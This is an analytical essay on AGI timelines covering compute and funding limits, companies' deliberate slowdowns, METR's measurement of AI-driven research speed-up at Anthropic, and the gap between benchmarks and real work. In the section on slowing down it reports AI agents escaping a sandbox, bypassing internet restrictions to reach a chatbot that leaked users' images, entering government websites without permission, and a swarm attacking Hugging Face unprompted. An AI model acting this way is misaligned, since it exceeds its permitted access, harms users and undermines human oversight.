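Investors will keep funding AI as long as revenue keeps up with costs. Todd wrote that frontier models were already earning over $10 billion a year and that revenue was more than quadrupling annually, slightly faster than the 3.7-fold rise in costs. But $10 billion in 2024, quadrupling every year, would become $41 trillion in 2030, more than the entire output of the United States today. Revenue growth must slow before then unless AI has transformed the economy.

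Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. At 35% a year, a fivefold increase in compute would take more than five years, compared with one year now.

### Electricity, chips and data

Even with enough money, companies can run into physical limits. Todd calculated that if AI chips kept selling at the early-2025 rate, they would be using over 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need over 40%. He judged that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, could produce five times as many by taking capacity away from phones, but that fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

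In 2024, Epoch AI reviewed power, chips, data and communication delays inside data centres, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, was probably feasible by 2030. Power and chip supply were the tightest limits. If training compute grew 5x a year from GPT-4's release, the largest run would reach that size at the end of 2028. Training runs could therefore reach physical limits slightly before financial ones, though builders have had two more years to add power since that estimate.

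A shortage of training data looks less likely to slow progress than it once did. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem, because models produce their own worked solutions. It helps much less where answers are hard to check, so a shortage of data may limit AI's progress in business strategy long after it has stopped limiting progress in mathematics.

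### Better algorithms

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Todd used a gain of about 3x a year. Other estimates run as high as 60x, mostly because they measure different things. The low estimates compare the compute that successive methods need to predict text or recognise images equally well. The highest compare the compute used by an earlier frontier model with what a later model needs to match it on benchmarks. Catching up is easier than leading, since the later developer can train on the leader's outputs and already knows what works. The high figures are therefore a better guide to how soon cheap copies will appear than to how fast the frontier will move.

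How much a compute shortage would slow progress depends on which estimate is right. On the low estimate, today's growth is 5x from compute and 3x from algorithms, or 15x together. If spending levelled off, the total would fall to about 4x, roughly half the pace on a logarithmic scale. On the 60x estimate, the pace would fall by only about a quarter. Both figures are optimistic, because with less compute researchers could run fewer experiments to test new algorithms. However, METR found no clear bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

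If the pace halved, the time horizon would double every eight months instead of every four. Whether that delays AGI beyond the window depends on when the slowdown starts. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon passes a working year in April 2029, and the financial squeeze in the table only begins around then.

### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Ord expects progress to slow sooner, from 2027, because he thinks developers have been using up gains they can make only once. Reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training when reasoning models first appeared. Todd estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on compute for reinforcement learning when training its R1 model, which left room for a thousandfold increase within a large company's budget. After such an increase, reinforcement learning makes up much of the cost of training, so every further tenfold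 increase multiplies the total cost.

Reinforcement learning also gives poor returns. Ord worked out from OpenAI's charts for o1 that it takes about 100 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think ten times longer. Longer thinking, however, adds to the cost of every run. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but an agent that needs ten times the computation costs ten times as much on every task. Models might then be able to do a month's work in a test and still be too expensive to use.

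Epoch AI's 2025 data show the price of a given level of performance falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. If an agent's bill grows in proportion to the length of its tasks, and that length doubles every four months, the bill would grow eightfold in a year at constant prices. Even a ninefold annual fall in price would cancel that increase.

That weakens Ord's point about running costs only if prices fall as fast for the newest abilities as they did for older ones. Cheaper answers don't remove his separate point about training, but a real revival of pretraining would for a while, because it would give developers a source of progress besides reinforcement learning. The disputed bend in OpenAI's loss curve is therefore important to his forecast. The rest of his case can't be tested until 2027.

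### Slowing down on purpose

Shortages can slow companies that want to go faster. Todd listed a recession, a war over Taiwan and a regulatory crackdown among the things that could delay AI, but in 2026 some developers chose to slow down.

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Reinforcement learning for models close to release stopped for only two weeks, and the largest planned run went ahead from 28 August.

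A month later OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, a pause it says came "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* traces the pause to security failures. In one, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also entered government websites without permission. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

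At the end of November it was still unclear whether the September pause was over. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so the pause had not stopped new releases for long, although some of the model's training may have happened before the pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and argued for slowing the whole industry. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

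His plan was first to have outside evaluators with employee-level access at each company, then to coordinate among democratic countries, and finally to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) added proposals for legislation but repeated that a full stop was neither feasible nor desirable. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Regulators could also block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for the thresholds.

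Anthropic has adopted a milder version of these rules. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models to improve future ones (BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

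By early December nobody could tell whether Anthropic would keep to the January date, and outsiders may never be able to confirm the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original schedule and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had told investors in October of a delay of "more than a month", and it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers saw no interruption. The embedded evaluators might eventually provide a check, but Mowshowitz judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have only partly kept their promise of employee-like access.

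Even if Anthropic does everything it has announced, the effect on the date of AGI will be small. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month doubling time, and the frontier as a whole slips by that much only if Anthropic's rivals wait too, which they have little reason to do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

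The waiting periods could matter more, depending on their length. Suppose a company finishes a markedly better model every four months. With a 14-day wait, each new model could still work on its successor for almost nine-tenths of that time. A 60-day wait would cut that to about half, and a 90-day wait to about a quarter. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so progress would slow by less than the share of time lost.

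Pachocki, of OpenAI, wants developers to agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that they will not pass until they can monitor their models well enough. He concedes that pretraining loss is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from reasoning. OpenAI's leaders endorsed thresholds in a separate essay on 30 November, but Webtekno notes that, unlike Amodei, they proposed no way to enforce them.

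A coordinated delay of two years, the upper end of what Amodei hoped for, would still leave much of the one-to-five-year window for AGI to arrive. If the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability doubles every four months, the delay would move the date it reaches a working year from April 2029 to April 2031. At the slowest rate, the date would move from March 2031 to March 2033, well outside the window.

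### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Unlike the AI Futures Project's dates, a prediction of what will actually happen has to include the chance of a slowdown:

P(AGI by 2031) = P(slowdown) × P(AGI by 2031 given a slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(AGI by 2031 given no slowdown)

Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 without a serious slowdown by governments or companies, and a 20% chance with one. If they think a slowdown is 40% likely, their overall prediction is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50%, or 38%. Someone who agrees about the technology but expects no slowdown would say 50%.

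The chance of a slowdown also depends on how fast AI improves. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that weaker models could not have caused, and Amodei changed his mind because progress had sped up. People therefore have the most reason to delay AGI when it is technically closest, and a forecaster who treats the speed of progress and the chance of a slowdown as independent will probably put too much weight on the earliest dates.

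## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Extending past trends assumes that people will keep improving AI at about the same rate. If AI does a growing share of that work, each model helps produce the next one sooner, and the extrapolated dates are too late. If the 80% time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working year in April 2029. If it instead doubled every two months from December 2026, it would reach a working year around February 2028, or earlier if the doubling time kept shrinking.

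Until 5 November 2026, most public information about this came from the developers themselves. That day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled and attributes most of the increase to AI.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times more productive a worker is with AI than without it. A progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. A large labour uplift may produce only a modest speed-up, because progress doesn't depend only on labour.

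Suppose AI makes half the work on a new model 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, as it was. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, so the whole is about 1.85 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days. In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/u)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *u* is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI sped up nine-tenths of the work by the same factor of 12, the whole project would go 5.7 times faster.

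This formula treats the mix of work as fixed, but researchers can shift towards work that AI speeds up, for example by planning each experiment more carefully. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that allows for this shift. She uses it to calculate the labour uplift needed to double overall progress.

Cotra first separates algorithms from computing power. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and AI researchers improve only the algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally to progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

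Second, finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips to run experiments on. If they matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate therefore takes nine times the labour, and Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

These two steps convert a labour uplift into a progress speed-up as follows, if compute and algorithms normally contribute equally:

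| Labour uplift | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 3 times | 1.7 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 6 times | 2.4 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 12 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. After several months, sustaining a doubled pace might take an uplift of about 10, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. She compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

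### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team carried out the assessment between mid-August and late October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

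Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The main measurement that METR could publish is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On benchmarks, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. These models matter because someone who saw only the released ones could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same.

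Based partly on the redacted material, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

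Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. From the unredacted evidence, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes researchers' reports of large gains in their own areas and early signs of Claude doing important research by itself in several parts of the training process. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI developing its own successors.) One researcher credited AI with promising discoveries because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

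80,000 Hours also notes that the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. The timing is weak evidence, because METR thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. The case that AI is the main cause today therefore depends largely on evidence about what kept the pace up during 2026, and outsiders can see little of it.

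METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, training data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, that seemed likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. According to 80,000 Hours, METR cannot rule out progress getting a lot faster within six months.

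### Disagreement over the size of the speed-up

The published estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, although 80,000 Hours reports that nearly all of METR's versions came out at around two. When other developers' models are included, the speed-up falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than they had. If Anthropic was catching up, the doubling overstates how much faster the frontier is moving.

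Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different argument. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that the remaining scores rise only 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which was redacted. This is a reason not to treat Ord's figure as a refutation of METR, but it doesn't help outsiders check METR's number.

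Researchers can partly check METR's result against public data. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli analysed these data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but came away convinced by it.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani relay two further caveats from METR. The acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster. Benchmarks can miss progress too. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores have not been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

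If the speed-up is 1.4-fold, AI has contributed much less than the headline figure suggests. Even if AI caused all of that speed-up, Cotra's first two steps imply a labour uplift of only about threefold. A permanent speed-up of that size would still shorten a four-month doubling time to just under three months.

### Anthropic's threshold and its reply

Anthropic had its own reason to measure the speed-up, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments tied to what its models can do, has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic can reach it in two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, is to observe or expect two years' progress at the baseline rate in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial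 part of the gain. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The baseline is demanding because it is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI.

In the public version of a risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed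 the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's assessment the day it came out. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the information was commercially sensitive and revealing what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

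Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

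The declaration adds only limited independent support for METR's estimate. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Still, Anthropic has a sound reason not to wait for measurements, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark trend shows it.

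In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a change in how generously they rate could be mistaken for a change in who does the work.

A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, passes 99% around June 2027. Two points are too few to determine which curve is right, and neither curve is evidence of whether the last tenth of the work is much harder to automate than the first. On 30 November, Amodei said, as quoted by techtrenches.dev, that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

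### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

On 10 November the AI Futures Project used METR's estimates to revise its forecast. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over all of AI research, would arrive before 2029. In the revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this milestone in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI down. They give top-expert-dominating AI, the group's closest equivalent to AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

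They read METR's results as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. The arithmetic is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, since progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused about 80% of the extra 0.9. That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at under 4%.

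The authors then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | What it relies on | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on who does its research | Late 2027 |
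| Uplift per ECI point | The growing boost from each further point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI software improving itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the authors include uncertainty about the model's settings. Like the methods based on labour uplift and automation levels, it assumes no further acceleration from automation, so all three would be too slow if AI keeps adding to the pace. The authors acknowledge that self-reports may overstate the uplift, which would have the opposite effect.

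The fourth method extends a recent pattern in which each extra ECI point must have added more to research productivity than the last. It gives December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI did no meaningful research work a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep the acceleration going.

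The February 2027 date comes from the group's main model. The group kept the model's existing settings and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's speed-up. In the typical future that remained, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the rise in most of the futures kept by the first filter.

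Filtering a model in this way has a problem. If its most aggressive version gave the observed result a chance of under 4%, either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the futures that survive the filter may be wrong in other ways too. The authors looked for the fault in the model's settings and structure but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly and warned that the model might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

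The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement between six separate estimates would be, because nearly all the methods depend on data from one company. METR's report was also the biggest influence on the authors' overall forecasts. If the total speed-up is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution is 1.3, not 1.7, and the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is much weaker.

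### Surveys, trials and everyday research

The largest estimates of AI's productivity gains come from Anthropic's staff. According to The Indian Express, those using the company's most capable internal model gave an average estimate that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected the estimates from informal polls on the company's chat system and from interviews.

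Cotra finds that 12 fits surprisingly well with the uplift of about 10 that she derived. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR showed in a trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

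The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is almost no evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. It is still useful evidence of how well people judge their own speed-up. The programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.8). Correcting for the same error would reduce the reported 12 to 8, which still gives a speed-up of 1.9 in the simple model. The speed-up would fall to 1.4 if the staff were overestimating fourfold. That is possible, since a person who says "12 times" may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most and forgetting the ones where it doesn't.

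METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Anthropic had used the survey to support a reassuring conclusion, but the same objections apply equally to an alarming one. METR did not base its November estimate on self-reports, which it again called hard to interpret.

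In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written after METR's assessment, Ramez Naam relies instead on records of the research tasks that developers give their AI models. Besides the 16 minutes he calculated for OpenAI, he reports a similar result for Google DeepMind, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, 41 times shorter than the benchmarks imply. METR had long expected a gap of up to tenfold, because experts in a field work faster than the newcomers it timed. Naam attributes the remaining factor of four to everyday research being far messier than a test.

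His data cover tasks that AI completes by itself, while the speed-up that METR describes comes mainly from AI assisting people. An assistant that often fails can still save time. Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to describe a three-hour task and check the result, and does the task personally if the AI fails. At OpenAI's October success rate of 46% for tasks of two to four hours, the researcher would spend an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, per task and be 1.5 times as productive. At 90% success, the researcher would be nearly five times as productive.

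An uplift of 1.5 is far below 12. Some of the difference could come from running many attempts at once, or from Anthropic's unreleased models being better than the ones in OpenAI's data. Even so, these figures are a reason to doubt that researchers at the leading companies are generally ten times as productive as they used to be.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Spending also pays for staff, data and experiments. But the finding makes the 80% figure harder to accept without the redacted evidence.

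### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. If the supply of chips stayed fixed while researchers used AI to keep doubling the efficiency of their algorithms, each doubling would make the AI better and so speed up research. It would also use up easy ideas, so the next doubling would take more research. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on which effect was larger.

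If a doubling makes research 1.5 times faster and the next one takes 1.3 times as much work, the next one takes 87% as long (1.3/1.5). If this ratio holds, each later doubling also takes 87% as long as the one before it. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 7.5 times the length of the first, so some physical limit would have to stop the process. If the two numbers are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI is still helping.

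Tom Cunningham and colleagues modelled this kind of feedback in a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, and judged in July 2026 that it was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their result, METR's trial and METR's criticism of the survey all came more than three months before METR's assessment. A later measurement could overturn their result, but a doubled pace at Anthropic does not do so by itself, because developers keep buying more chips, which can support a fast pace even when the feedback would die out without them. If spending levelled off around 2030, weak feedback would fade too, while self-sustaining feedback would continue on the existing hardware.

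Some researchers now expect the stronger kind of loop. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. 80,000 Hours reports that Ryan Greenblatt says he was seriously wrong to expect a much smaller speed-up in 2026, and that he calls METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

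The supply of chips for experiments is probably the main obstacle to such a rapid outcome. In Cotra's simple model, raising the labour uplift from 12 to 100 would raise the progress speed-up only from 2.2 to 5.5, even before discoveries become harder. AI could ease this constraint by learning more from each experiment or working out which ones to skip. To do so, it would need to develop research taste, which goes well beyond writing code quickly.

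## Would an AI that passes these tests be able to do most human work?

Most of the evidence for AGI by 2031 comes from benchmarks. It supports the forecast only if a system that scores high enough could also do the jobs people do. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons, and the events of 2026 have weakened some of those reasons far more than others.

### Tidy tasks with checkable answers

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, questioned in 2025 whether METR's tasks represent most human work. The tasks came mainly from software engineering and related fields, where models are unusually strong. Each had unambiguous instructions and a clear way to score the result. Newman's impression was that few if any required the agent to negotiate with a supplier, work with a colleague or search a company's files for background missing from the instructions.

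He also questioned whether one growth rate applies to all work. Solar panels and wind turbines each get cheaper at a predictable rate as production grows, but the rates differ. AI might likewise improve quickly at programming and slowly at something else.

METR examined part of this problem in its original paper by rating tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". A task is messier if, for example, mistakes are irreversible, each attempt uses up limited resources, or success is hard to measure. According to a summary on the programming blog emptysqua.re, messiness hinders AI more than it hinders people, but AI has improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

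The best reply to Newman is that time horizons on messy and tidy tasks grow at a similar rate, which would make the gap between them a fixed delay. If an agent's time horizon on messy tasks is an eighth of its horizon on tidy ones, it is three doublings behind, or one year at four months per doubling.

However, METR's tasks cover only the tidy end of the scale. Second Thoughts points out that their messiness scores average 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeds 8, whereas METR would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. The newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which favours tidy tasks, so AI may now be improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

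METR later tested how much automatic grading misses. It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it for breaking unrelated code, ignoring the project's conventions or failing to fix the bug. According to emptysqua.re, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally do. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, all now superseded, so it doesn't measure how current models would do.

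In Hong's more recent test at Epoch AI, even GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard, which suggests that a gap remains. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. One user's preference is weak evidence, but it fits Hong's result.

Prose is an example of work that no program can grade reliably. In late November Mowshowitz called AI remarkably bad at writing, while Dan Hendrycks, a researcher he quotes, thought Google's Gemini Neon was great at it. When experienced readers disagree this much about quality, developers have no clear target to train towards.

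### Half the attempts may fail

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has long argued that they are too unreliable for important work. A 50% time horizon is open to this criticism, since an employee who failed half of their assignments would soon lose the job.

The failures matter more if nobody notices them. Suppose AI saves $200 of labour on each task, and an unnoticed mistake costs $10,000. Using the AI then saves money only if unnoticed mistakes affect fewer than 2% of tasks. But if a program can detect the failures, the agent can try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

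Real attempts at the same task aren't independent. GPT-5, for example, never succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and had mixed results on only another third. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, five attempts at each task would raise its overall success rate only from 50% to 66%.

People fail too, and METR's task lengths leave out human failures, as emptysqua.re notes. But a person who gets stuck usually knows it and can tell someone, so the failure does less harm.

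Error rates are also falling. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that OpenAI's mid-tier model GPT-6.1 Terra failed 16.7% of the tasks in an internal benchmark, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor. If those rates held for a job of ten such tasks, the chance of completing it without an error would rise from about one in 2,000 to one in six. But the benchmark is OpenAI's own, and one in six is still far too low for most jobs.

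Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, has described reliability as a "march of nines". Going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and reaching 99.9% takes as much again. Terra's error rate fell by a factor of 3.2. If every new generation reduced errors by the same factor, each further nine would take about two generations. Marcus's objection would then hold for several more years in work where errors have serious consequences, but it would be much weaker where mistakes matter little or are easy to catch.

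### Unfamiliar problems

Models have learned from an enormous amount of text, so a high score may only mean that the questions resembled something in it. The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles designed to be new to the model. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, says in its *Leaderboard* that the first two versions measured passive reasoning, while ARC-AGI-3 requires agents to adapt to interactive environments. The agent has to explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, work out its rules and goal, and plan effective moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

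In 2025 Newman pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve almost no ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though people often solved them in a few minutes. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% on it. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two scores differ because one set-up lets the model keep more information as it plays. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses OpenAI-specific features to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to apply compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue.

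TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard set-up. In cases that Astra solved in both set-ups, OpenAI's used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. TNW also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the lower score came from the standard set-up.

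The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies, since every model gets the same software. The 99.9% figure is a better guide to what Astra can do in a well-designed product, and arguably a fairer comparison with people, since people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. In a statement published by OpenAI, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The result is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't handle anything new. But the games are small worlds with consistent rules and a definite way to win, and a new job often has neither.

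### Learning on the job

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. One of his main reasons was that models don't keep learning after training, so they forget what a user has explained unless software saves it and supplies it again. Cotra, who expects AGI much sooner, concedes that models have this weakness.

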